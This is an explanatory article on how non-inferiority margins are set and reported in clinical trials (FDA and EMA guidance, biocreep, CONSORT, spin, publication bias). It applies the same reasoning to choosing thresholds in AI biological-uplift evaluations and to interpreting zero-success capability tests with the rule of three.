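The margin, meaning how large a difference would matter, has to be set before a trial begins because it can't be derived from the trial's own data. The company or research team running the trial usually sets it, and a wider margin lets them enroll fewer patients and pass more easily. Drug regulators therefore try to tie the margin to earlier evidence. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes how to do this when giving patients a placebo would be unethical and a company compares its new drug with an established one instead.

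### The old drug's effect as a ceiling

Without a placebo group, investigators can see how the new drug compares with the old one, but not whether either of them works. They have to take that information from earlier trials in which some patients got a placebo. The FDA uses the term M1 for the old drug's whole effect over placebo.

If the old drug cures at least 40% of patients and placebo cures 30%, M1 is 10 percentage points. If the new trial rules out a shortfall of 10 points or more, the new drug must cure more than 30% of patients, so it works. With a margin of 12 points, a drug that cured 29%, fewer than placebo, could pass as non-inferior. The FDA therefore does not allow a margin larger than M1, even where doctors would consider a larger loss unimportant.

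The earlier trials give only an estimate of the old drug's effect, so companies usually use the cautious end of its 95% confidence interval. For example, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase was the old drug in a trial of a newer one, reteplase. In pooled placebo trials, streptokinase lowered the death rate after a heart attack by an estimated 2.6 percentage points. The lower end of the interval was 2.1 points, so that was M1.

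A drug that barely beats placebo would be a bad replacement for one that saves lives. Companies therefore normally have to meet a smaller margin, M2, the largest loss of the old drug's effect that doctors would accept. If the old drug's proven effect is at least 10 points and the new drug must keep at least half of it, M2 is 5 points. A trial whose 95% interval allows a shortfall of up to 7 points has shown that the new drug works, but not that it keeps half the effect. If the interval reaches 11 points, the trial has not even shown that the new drug works. For reteplase, M2 was 1.05 points, half of 2.1. The trial ruled out an increase in deaths of that size, and the FDA approved the drug.

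The agency is strict about M1 and more relaxed about M2, because M2 is a matter of clinical judgement. It might accept a trial that could show only that the new drug keeps at least 48% of the old drug's effect, when the plan called for 50%.

### Does the old effect still hold?

The method depends on the constancy assumption, which is that the old drug would have beaten placebo by as much in the new trial as it did in the earlier ones. The new trial has no placebo group, so researchers cannot check this directly. If the old drug's real advantage in the new trial is 8 points instead of 10, ruling out a loss of 5 guarantees only 3 points of benefit over placebo, which is less than half of the old drug's advantage. If the advantage is only 4 points, ruling out a loss of 5 does not guarantee any benefit over placebo.

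A drug's effect can shrink as other treatments improve. ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure in trials that added them to the treatments of the time. Doctors have since added beta blockers and spironolactone to standard care, and the FDA acknowledges that nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still add as much benefit when taken with those drugs.

It is also unclear which quantity should stay constant. A drug that always prevents a quarter of treatment failures might cut them from 80% to 60% among very ill patients, a drop of 20 percentage points, and from 20% to 15% among healthier patients, a drop of 5. Someone who derived a 20-point margin from the first group and used it in the second would allow a loss four times as large as the drug's entire effect in that second group.

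Deaths after heart attacks were becoming rarer as care improved, so the FDA switched to relative risks for later clot-dissolving drugs. One of these, tenecteplase, was tested against an older drug, alteplase, which reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. To keep half of that reduction, tenecteplase needed a relative risk of at most 0.89 against placebo. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gives 1.14, the margin for tenecteplase against alteplase. The upper limit on that relative risk in the trial was 1.104, so tenecteplase passed.

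### Why half?

The FDA justifies the customary 50% partly on practical grounds, since trials that had to show that a drug keeps 60% or more of the old drug's effect would be impractically large. In the example with a 40% cure rate, a trial with a 2.5% one-sided error rate and 90% power needs about 504 patients per arm to rule out the loss of the whole effect. It needs about 2,018 to show that half remains, 3,152 for 60%, and 12,609 for 80%. The loss of benefit that regulators accept therefore depends partly on how large a trial can practically be.

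Industry thought even this too demanding. In comments on the 2010 draft guidance, EFSPI, the European federation of pharmaceutical-industry statisticians, argued that meeting M1 should be enough because it shows that a drug works. It also argued that the choice of M2 was subjective and often poorly understood. The FDA did not provide a new definition, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*. The agency argued in its defence that a less effective drug can itself be dangerous when the disease is contagious or life-threatening.

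European regulators object from the other side. In a draft issued for consultation, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the agency treats the share to be kept mainly as insurance against a failure of the constancy assumption. If earlier trials put the old drug's advantage between 10 and 16 points, a margin of 4 keeps at least 60% of the lower figure. But the agency does not accept such a percentage as a clinical justification. If an antibiotic cures 80% of patients and 20% recover unaided, a new drug could keep half the effect and cure only 50%, which no doctor would accept. (In practice, the FDA commonly uses margins of 10 to 15 points for antibiotics.)

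The two agencies also disagree about whether a drug's other benefits can justify a wider margin. The FDA may allow a wider M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects, but the European draft rejects assumed advantages as a reason to widen the margin at the planning stage. The draft also says that if a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a loss that matters, the company should admit this rather than pick an "arbitrary achievable margin".

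Regulators have also differed over how large the margin should be. In the 1990s the FDA accepted a margin of 20 percentage points in antibiotic trials where the better drug cured 70 to 79% of patients, while European guidance from 1997 proposed 10 points as the general rule.

Agreement is even weaker outside the approval process. *Noninferiority Margin Size and Acceptance of Trial Results*, a survey of clinicians, notes that researchers choose the margin without firmly established norms, and cites a median margin of 9 percentage points in drug trials whose main outcomes involved mortality. That is more than four times the whole proven effect of streptokinase, though it is not always too wide, because the trials cover diseases with very different death rates.

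Many researchers do not explain how they chose their margin. Rehal, Morris and colleagues (2016), in *Non-inferiority trials*, reviewed 168 trials in leading medical journals and found that nearly all stated a margin but fewer than half gave a reason for it, and those reasons included phrases such as "deemed appropriate". *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a justification in 62 of 114 trials, of which 30 cited clinicians' judgement and 20 cited patients' judgement.

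Both agencies do agree that a company whose trial fails to show superiority cannot look at the results, choose a margin they satisfy, and then claim non-inferiority. The European agency's reason is that nobody could convincingly show that the data had not influenced the choice.

### Losing a little each time

Even a sensible margin can do damage if researchers reuse it. Suppose placebo cures 30% of patients, drug A cures 40%, and each later drug truly cures 2 percentage points fewer than the one before. With a margin of 5 points and 2,018 patients per arm, each new drug has about an even chance of passing. If doctors adopt the drugs that pass, and each becomes the comparison for the next, five replacements bring the cure rate down to placebo's 30%, even if every trial is sound.

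This gradual loss is called biocreep. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing margins at least partly on the old drug's placebo-controlled trials, not only on a later comparison between two active drugs. In the example, this would show that drug B's proven advantage over placebo is smaller than drug A's, so drug C would have to meet a tighter margin.

Some fields are more exposed to biocreep than others. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that researchers tested coronary stents and heart valves for non-inferiority against rival products, often with relative margins above 1.5. It warned of biocreep when researchers test each generation only against the last. Poor trial conduct adds to the risk. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other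 treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

It is uncertain how much degradation occurs. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) used the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials to simulate which new treatments would pass. In their middle scenario, which assumes that 69% of the new treatments are truly worse than the old ones, a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56% chance of being worse. "Worse" here includes trivially worse. Even so, the margins filtered out fewer inferior treatments than readers might expect from the label "non-inferior".

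### The psychologists' version

Psychologists rarely have an old treatment with a known effect over placebo, so they usually have no M1. Instead of a margin, they can use Lakens's smallest effect size of interest, which they can justify in several ways.

A theory may predict how large an effect must be to explain something, as in the earlier example of muscle acidity. Researchers can also ask the people affected, for instance to find the smallest change on a pain scale that patients notice. For a school programme or a therapy, they can work out the smallest benefit that would justify the cost. When repeating an earlier experiment, some researchers use the effect size that the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting, which is about half a standard deviation for a study with 20 people per group. They reason that if the true effect is smaller than this, the original study was too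 small to provide much evidence about it.

Lakens also allows researchers who have no better basis for choosing a margin to use the smallest effect their resources let them detect reliably. This is close to the "achievable margin" that the European regulators reject. It is defensible in basic research, because the next team can see which effects remain untested. But a laboratory's limited budget is no evidence that smaller effects are harmless, so people who intend to act on a null result need to know whether its margin was set by resources or by which effects matter.

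### What is the margin for an AI capability?

A developer who reports that a model gives novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon has some margin in mind, even without stating a number. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of developers' commitments, most of which are expressed in words rather than numbers. OpenAI promises to track whether models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic promises to track whether they "significantly help" people deploy such weapons. "Meaningful" and "significantly" are as open to interpretation as "clinically acceptable" is in a drug trial.

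Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to measure uplift as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

If 5% of people complete a task without the model and 25% complete it with the model, U is 5. Researchers would design each study to have 95% power, at a significance level of 0.05, to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of such an effect.

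A study with the usual 80% power has a 20% chance of missing the effect it was designed to detect, compared with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm. In AI capability evaluation, missing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so the usual balance, which makes sense when false alarms are the worse error, doesn't fit. Power of 95% makes the two risks equal. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 5% to 25% then takes about 76 people per group, which is affordable, while detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 715 per group.

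If the result is non-significant, Vaccaro and colleagues want an equivalence test with policy-relevant bounds fixed in advance. They neither specify the bounds nor derive the figure of 5. Using 5 as a planning target ensures that a study can detect a fivefold uplift, but using it as an equivalence margin would let a developer describe a model that quadruples novices' success as having no uplift that matters.

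A developer could announce, before the study, the ratio at which it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic already uses the ratio in its uplift studies, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. Announcing a number in advance would meet the regulators' demand about timing, but it would not explain why that number is right, and the company that wants to release the model would still have chosen it.

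### Why a ratio misleads near zero

Ratios suit heart-attack trials because experience suggests that a drug's relative effect varies less than its absolute effect when death rates change. There is no comparable evidence for uplift, and almost nobody succeeds unaided at the tasks that worry evaluators most.

If 1,000 people attempt something dangerous, a model that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% adds 4 successes, while one that raises it from 5% to 25% adds 200. Both are fivefold uplifts. A fivefold uplift is impossible once more than 20% of people succeed without help. A model that raised the rate from 30% to 90% would give only a threefold uplift.

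When success rates are near zero, the estimate also depends on one or two people. Suppose that in a study with 76 people per group, five succeed with the model and one succeeds without it. The ratio is 5. It would be 2.5 if one more person in the control group had succeeded, and infinite if nobody in that group had. Even if the model made no difference, six successes would split at least this unevenly about one time in five.

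Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that a model has enabled people to do something they could not do before, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This is reasonable if the true success rate without the model is zero. But a control group with no successes may have been too small to contain one. If exactly one participant succeeds in a study with two equal groups, there is an even chance that the ratio will be infinite even if the model has no effect.

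Ruling out a large ratio takes many participants when successes are rare. By a rough approximation, a study needs about seven expected successes in each group to have 90% power to exclude a fivefold ratio when the model makes no difference. That means about 130 people per group if the success rate is 5%, and about 1,300 if it is 0.5%.

Using the difference in percentage points avoids dividing by a tiny number, but a fixed margin in points can also mislead. An increase from 0.01% to 1% is less than one point, but it could still be alarming if a single success might kill thousands of people. Evaluators therefore need both success rates and some idea of how much harm each additional success could do. For tasks scored by quality, even the ratio's meaning is doubtful, because it depends on where the scale starts. An improvement from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 looks like a doubling, but if the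 scale ran from 0 to 4, the same improvement would be from 1 to 3 and look like a tripling.

### Working back from expected harm

Another way to choose a margin is to start with the harm that people want to prevent. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports some of the numbers this requires. They come from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey was about a trial in which the non-profit Active Site tested whether AI models helped novices with laboratory tasks.

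The respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. They also estimated how that chance would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave various results. If 25% of novices succeeded with the models and 5% without, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which Parry and colleagues describe as a twofold increase in risk. The forecasters therefore expected the risk to rise by less than the fivefold uplift in the laboratory.

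The survey makes it possible to sketch a margin. An increase of 0.4 percentage points in the yearly risk of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people amounts to 400 expected deaths a year. Suppose a government would tolerate no more than a tenth of that from the spread of such models. If risk rises in a straight line with the novices' success rate, a tenth of the risk corresponds to a tenth of the 20-point uplift, so the margin is 2 points, from 5% to 7%. As a ratio, that is 1.4. (The straight line is not far off. For a 50% success rate, the median forecast was 1.3%, and the line gives 1.2%.)

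Ruling out a 2-point increase with 90% power would take about 2,035 people per group, but Active Site's eight-week trial had only 153 participants in total. An evaluator with so few participants will be tempted to choose a margin large enough to test with 153 people. The European regulators would advise reporting that the study cannot exclude an increase that matters.

The estimates behind this calculation are weak. The middle half of the respondents' first estimates of the outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Their estimates were closer together after they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They had also overestimated how much the models would help in the original trial. Their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey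 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

Someone answering the question may also infer from a large uplift in a future trial that AI has become more capable in general, and raise their estimate of the risk for that reason. The increase from 0.3% to 0.7% is therefore not an estimate of the harm that one model's release would cause. The sketch is still useful because, unlike a bare threshold of "fivefold", it separates the tolerable risk, which is a political choice, from the link between laboratory success and outbreaks, which further research could estimate better.

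### Where the medical anchor is missing

An uplift study only partly lacks what drug regulators have in M1, a measured effect over placebo. The drug trial needs M1 because it has no placebo group, whereas an uplift study includes people working without the model, so it measures the baseline directly instead of taking it from earlier research. It more closely resembles a trial of a drug's safety, for which the European draft bases the margin on an acceptable increase in risk.

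Evaluators therefore have to make a judgement like the one behind M2, which industry called subjective, but without M1 to limit it. A drug company cannot justify a margin wider than the old drug's proven effect, but nothing comparable stops an AI developer from deciding that only a tenfold uplift would matter.

Medicine does not always have an anchor either. *Short-course antimicrobial therapy for paediatric respiratory infections (SAFER)*, a trial of shorter antibiotic treatment for children with pneumonia, could not follow the FDA's method because nobody has reliable modern data on how often such children fail to recover on placebo. The FDA considers it "difficult or impossible" to define a margin when the cure rates with and without treatment rest only on doctors' impressions.

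A greater difference is what the studies measure. The trials of reteplase and tenecteplase counted deaths. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so evaluators use proxy tasks, safe exercises that require some of the same skills. A margin of 2 points on a proxy task is meaningful only if we know how success on that task relates to success at the dangerous one. Drug regulators face a mild version of this problem when they relate a margin to outcomes that patients care about, and the European draft warns that interpretation is difficult when the correlation between outcomes is low or unknown.

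Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing how well proxy tasks predict performance on similar tasks before relying on them. Their example of strong prediction is an R² above 0.25, which could still leave almost three-quarters of the variation in the other task unexplained. Researchers can also run this check only on tasks safe enough to study, so applying the result to the dangerous task is still an extrapolation. Evaluators make the same extrapolation when they test a model on its own and set a rule-out threshold, a score below which they will conclude that the capability is absent.

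Something like biocreep can also happen in AI evaluation. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift relative to the tools people already have, which increasingly include older AI models. If each new model adds 50% to what people could do with the previous one, every model falls far short of a fivefold threshold, but four in succession multiply success by about five. To guard against this, evaluators can do what *A victim of its own progress* recommends for drugs and keep a fixed comparison, such as people with no AI model, alongside the comparison with current tools.

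As for who should approve the margin, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, keep a secure register of planned uplift studies. Independent reviewers would examine each study's methods before anyone collected data. The institutes would restrict access to the register, because publishing a detailed plan for measuring how much an AI helps someone build a weapon could be dangerous.

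## What must a clinical trial report when it finds no difference, and do authors comply?

A margin fixed in advance protects readers only if the trial's report states it, and the same is true of the planned number of patients and the outcome the investigators planned to measure. Many medical journals therefore ask authors to follow CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist that dates from 1996. Altman, who with Bland had objected to the word "negative", helped write the 2001 and 2010 versions. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items.

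CONSORT covers what authors report, not how they run the trial. A trial with far too few patients can comply with every item if its authors report its size openly.

### What CONSORT requires

Authors must explain how they chose the sample size, including the difference they wanted to detect, the power and every other assumption. In a companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the CONSORT group rejects power calculations that use a trial's own results, because they have "no value" and may mislead readers. If the trial enrolled fewer patients than planned, the authors should explain why. The octreotide trialists disclosed how far short they had fallen, but made a mistake in their conclusion.

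For every main and secondary outcome, authors must give the result in each group and the estimated effect with a measure of its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. A p-value alone is not enough. One of the guide's examples of good reporting is from a trial comparing an exercise programme with usual care after surgery. At 12 months, 33 of 135 patients in the exercise group (24%) had lymphoedema, a swelling caused by trapped fluid, compared with 36 of 139 (26%) in the usual-care group. Although these percentages are close, the odds ratio for usual care against exercise was 1.17, with an interval from 0.62 to 2.23, so exercise might cut the odds of lymphoedema by more than half or raise them by about 60%.

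A trial can also find no difference because patients did not receive the treatment properly. The 2025 version has a new item that asks authors to describe how the treatment was actually delivered and taken. The guide cites a review of 192 drug trials in major chronic diseases, only a third of which reported whether patients took their medication. It also quotes a trial of knee-ligament surgery in which some patients assigned to surgery never had it. Its authors wrote that the true benefit might be somewhat greater than their main analysis suggested.

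The rules on harms are stricter than in earlier versions. Authors must describe how they looked for harms, because reporting none means little if nobody asked the patients. If they checked systematically for a particular harm, they should report the result even when the count is zero. The CONSORT group also strongly discourages authors from reporting only harms above some frequency or severity, and warns that randomised trials cannot detect differences in rare harms. As an example of unreported harms, the guide cites a reanalysis of individual patient data from six trials of gabapentin, the drug in Greenland's court case. The reanalysis found evidence of important harms that the published reports had not disclosed.

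### Extra rules for non-inferiority and equivalence trials

CONSORT was written mainly for trials that look for a difference. The group published an extension, *Reporting of noninferiority and equivalence randomized trials*, in 2006 and updated it in 2012. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes and catalogues reporting guidelines, has had a further update on its list of *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* since May 2025. Hopewell and colleagues advise authors to use the existing extension in the meantime.

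The extension requires authors to identify the trial as a non-inferiority or equivalence trial, explain why they chose that design, state and justify the margin, and base the sample size on it. They should also compare their patients, treatments and outcomes with those of the earlier trials that showed the old treatment worked, to help readers judge whether the old treatment's effect still holds. For the results, the extension recommends a figure showing the confidence interval against the margin. The wording of the conclusion should match that comparison.

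Authors should also state which patients they analysed. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in the group to which they were assigned, whatever treatment they took. In an ordinary trial this is the cautious choice, because patients who switch treatments make the groups more alike and a difference harder to find. In a non-inferiority trial, that similarity can make a worse treatment appear non-inferior. A per-protocol analysis, restricted to patients who followed the plan, avoids that problem but loses the protection of randomisation, since the patients who drop out may differ from those who stay. Because either analysis can mislead, the usual advice is to report both.

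### How to word an inconclusive result

The CONSORT guide tells authors to avoid "the common error" of reading a non-significant result as evidence of equivalence, and to consider whether the confidence interval includes a clinically important effect, whatever the p-value. If a trial is underpowered, they should therefore call the result inconclusive and state which effects remain possible.

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, gives similar advice in the *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Interventions*. It warns reviewers not to confuse "no evidence of an effect" with "evidence of no effect". It also warns against the opposite mistake of wishful wording, such as writing that the studies were "too small to detect a reduction in mortality", which assumes that there was a reduction to detect. The handbook suggests that reviewers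 imagine how they would have worded the conclusion if the results had pointed the other way. If the confidence interval includes both benefit and harm, a conclusion that mentions one should mention the other.

Cochrane reviewers rate the certainty of a body of evidence with a system called GRADE, which has standard wording for each level. When the best estimate is that a treatment makes no important difference, they write that it "results in little to no difference" if certainty is high, add "likely" or "probably" if it is moderate, and write that it "may result in little to no difference" if it is low. If certainty is very low, they write only that "the evidence is very uncertain".

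These sentences separate the size of an effect from the confidence in it, unlike a phrase such as "no significant difference". The low-certainty sentence is the weakest of them because a reviewer can use it when the estimate is near zero but the interval is wide. A hurried reader may then find it mildly reassuring, even though the data are also compatible with a serious effect. Printing the interval beside the sentence reduces this risk.

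The table applies this advice to the lymphoedema result and to three invented trials, the first two of which are the worked examples with 50 and 300 patients per arm.

| Result | Faulty wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of 60% and 62%; 90% interval −18 to +14 points | "The treatments were equally effective." | "The trial was inconclusive. The new treatment's success rate could be up to 18 points lower or 14 points higher." |
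| Success rates of 60% and 62%; 90% interval −8.5 to +4.5 points; margin 10 | "The treatments were equivalent (p = 0.62)." | "The treatments were equivalent within the planned margin of 10 points (90% interval −8.5 to +4.5)." |
| Odds ratio for lymphoedema 1.17; 95% interval 0.62 to 2.23 | "Exercise had no effect on lymphoedema." | "It remains unclear whether exercise affects lymphoedema. It could more than halve the odds or raise them by about 60%." |
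| Non-inferiority trial; 95% interval −7 to +1 points; margin 5 | "The new drug was inferior." | "The trial did not show non-inferiority. The new drug could be up to 7 points worse or 1 point better." |

In the second row, the faulty conclusion happens to be right, but the p-value does not support it. The last row contains the opposite mistake, which is to conclude inferiority from a failure to show non-inferiority.

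### How well do authors follow the extension?

The most detailed check is *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials*, by Schiller, Burchardi and colleagues (2012). They searched for all such trials published in English in 2009, except bioequivalence studies, and found 209 reports, 167 of non-inferiority trials and 42 of equivalence trials.

| What the report contained | Share of the 209 reports |
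|---|---|
| The margin | 94% |
| A reason for the margin | 24% |
| A sample size that took the margin into account | 78% |
| Everything needed to recalculate the sample size | 59% |
| Results with a confidence interval | 85% |
| A figure showing the interval against the margin | 16% |
| Both intention-to-treat and per-protocol results | 42% |
| An accurate and comprehensible conclusion | 79% |

Authors nearly always stated the threshold for deciding whether their treatment passed, but they explained how they chose it in only 51 of the 209 reports. They gave only clinical reasons in 31 of those reports and only statistical reasons in five. In the other 15, they combined the two or used the results of an earlier study.

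The last row of the table may matter most, because many readers take away only a paper's main message. Schiller and colleagues judged 14 conclusions wrong and another 30 incomprehensible given the results. Equivalence trials did worse than non-inferiority trials. (The article's text puts the share of equivalence trials with an incomprehensible conclusion at 43%, but its table shows nine of 42, or 21%.) Only 16 of the 209 reports cited the extension.

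Deciding whether authors have justified a margin takes some judgement. When two reviewers rated the same articles on this point, their agreement was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This may partly explain why other surveys found higher figures. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* (Wangge, Klungel and colleagues, 2010) examined 232 drug trials and found that 97.8% reported the margin and 45.7% reported how the investigators had determined it. Schiller and colleagues suggest that the two surveys could differ because Wangge excluded non-drug trials.

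Reviews differ on whether reporting of the margin has improved. A more recent one, *Non-Inferiority Trials: A Systematic Review on Methodological Quality and Reporting Standards*, found that about half of articles justified the margin, which it compares with 30% to 45% in earlier studies. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* covered 273 trials and found no trend of improvement. It linked better reporting only to publication in a high-impact journal. Only 17.2% of the margins in that review were based on historical evidence about the old treatment, the basis the FDA prefers.

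Rehal and colleagues propose that journals refuse to accept a non-inferiority trial until its authors have justified the margin. Editors could easily enforce this rule, though some would presumably accept "deemed appropriate" as a justification.

### Spin

A report can include every required number and still mislead in its prose. In *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (2010), Boutron, Dutton and colleagues studied 72 trial reports published in December 2006, all with a non-significant result for the main outcome. They looked for "spin", meaning writing that makes the treatment seem beneficial anyway or distracts readers from the main result.

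They found spin in 18% of the titles, 58% of the conclusions in abstracts and 50% of the conclusions in the main text. Some authors emphasised a significant result for a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients. Others reported that patients in the treatment group had improved since the start of the trial, which they might have done without treatment. Some also presented the non-significant result as proof that the new treatment was as good as the old one.

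This claim of equivalence is the error Altman and Bland described, and here it benefits whoever makes it. A company whose drug fails to beat an established one can call the two "equally effective" without having set a margin for equivalence or enrolled enough patients to test it. Deciding what counts as spin involves judgement, and Boutron and colleagues did not claim to know whether authors meant to mislead. They defined spin as errors that favour the treatment, so their figures don't measure how often authors undersell one.

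### Trials that disappear and outcomes that change

Readers can't correct for spin in an unpublished trial. If investigators or journals tend to drop null results, the published trials will exaggerate the benefits of treatment. In the earlier example, with 50 patients per arm and success rates around 60%, a difference has to reach about 19 percentage points to be significant. If the true benefit is 5 points, every significant result in the treatment's favour will overstate it by a factor of almost four or more, so a reader who sees only those trials will never see an accurate estimate.

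Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, could measure selective publication because drug companies must submit their trial results to the FDA whether or not they publish them. The FDA judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that conveyed a positive result, and three appeared with results that matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the published trials seemed positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive.

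Investigators can also publish the trial but change its main outcome. Most trials measure several outcomes, so if the main one shows no difference, investigators may be tempted to present another as the main one. The CONSORT guide cites a comparison of 102 trials with their original protocols, which found that 62% of the reports had changed, added or omitted at least one main outcome. In a set of 48 trials funded by the Canadian government's health research agency, the main outcomes differed between protocol and report in 40%. None of the 150 reports mentioned a change.

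CONSORT allows some changes, provided that authors disclose the important ones and give their reasons. In one of the guide's examples, a monitoring board found in a masked analysis that a trial was recording fewer deaths than expected and would have too little power. The steering committee therefore added a second main outcome, which counted hospital admissions for heart problems as well as deaths, and the authors explained the change in their report.

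Trial registration lets anyone identify trials that never appeared in a journal, and compare the outcomes reported in an article with those planned. Investigators enter the trial in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov before enrolling patients, and list the outcomes they will measure. The leading medical journals have made this a condition of publication for trials that began after mid-2005. Some registries also hold results, and US law requires results from many drug trials to be posted whether or not a journal accepts the paper.

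Trial registrations rarely show that investigators chose their noninferiority margins in advance. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* followed trials from registration to publication. In a sample from 2010 to 2015, 3.0% stated the margin when they registered and another 11.7% added it later, while 94.2% stated it in the published article. Of the trials that posted results on the registry, only 59.8% gave the margin there. Among trials from 2022 and 2023, 9.2% stated the margin at registration. Many investigators probably had the margin in a protocol from the start, but a reader who has only the registry and the article cannot distinguish them from those who chose it after seeing the data.

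### Registered Reports

Registration does not stop a journal from rejecting a null result. Under Registered Reports, a format that began in psychology and neuroscience, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before there are any results. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers carry out the plan properly.

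*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers chosen at random. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

Honest, complete reporting would be unlikely to produce the 96% success rate. Even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, their studies would need an average power of 96% to reach it, and few studies in the field have power close to that. The 44% rate is much easier to explain, because if half the hypotheses were true and the studies had 80% power, about 42% would find support, including false positives.

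The format may not have caused the whole difference. Many of the Registered Reports were replications, and researchers may choose the format when they doubt a claim or expect a null result. Still, only an unusually large difference in the hypotheses themselves would explain a gap of 52 points.

### Better trials, or better descriptions?

The evidence that reporting rules improve reports is fairly good, though not conclusive. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. In that review, trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than trials in other journals. But journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors and attract better-run trials, and Hopewell and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a causal effect.

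Reporting has improved slowly even on basic points. The CONSORT guide cites surveys in which the share of trial reports describing a sound method for assigning patients at random rose from 21% in 2000 to 34% in 2006. Later studies put the share between 32% and about 40%.

For non-inferiority trials, Schiller and colleagues compared their reports from 2009 with 162 from 2003 and 2004, before the extension came out, and concluded that there had been "no relevant improvement". Their figures are more encouraging. The share of reports that justified the margin rose by 4 points, which is inconclusive (95% interval −4.5 to +12.5), but the share of non-inferiority trials that met all four main methodological criteria (defining the margin, using it to set the sample size, giving an interval, and reporting both analyses) rose by 17 points (interval 6.6 to 27.5). However, different reviewers had assessed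 the earlier reports, and the number of trials per year had almost tripled, perhaps with more of them in journals that did not enforce the rules.

Reporting may improve without the trials themselves improving. Investigators have to change how they plan a trial to set the sample size from the margin, but they can satisfy most of the other items when they write it up. For example, they can add a confidence interval to the report of a trial that was too small, or justify a margin they chose because it required fewer patients.

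Registration seems more likely to have changed what investigators do, because it restricts their choices before they have data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when investigators had to register that outcome in advance, only two did. Ordinary care for heart disease had also improved, which left new treatments less room to help, so registration may explain only part of the drop. But a fall from 57% to 8% is large, and it is what one would expect if some earlier investigators chose their main outcome after seeing the results.

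## What does it show when a model fails every attempt?

Many capability evaluations have no control group. Testers give a model a task, let it try n times and count the successes. If there are none, the usual formula for the standard error also gives zero, as though the result were certain. Surgeons and drug-safety researchers often have the same kind of data, because a complication they worry about may not have happened yet. They use a short calculation to work out how common it could still be.

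### The highest rate that zero successes leave open

Suppose the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. It fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and it fails all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible success rate, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

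When a model fails all n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were higher, n failures in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. After 20 failures, the bound is about 14%.

There is a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in a *JAMA* article called *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

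| Failures in a row | Exact bound | Rule of three | Chance of this run if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 90% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 37% |
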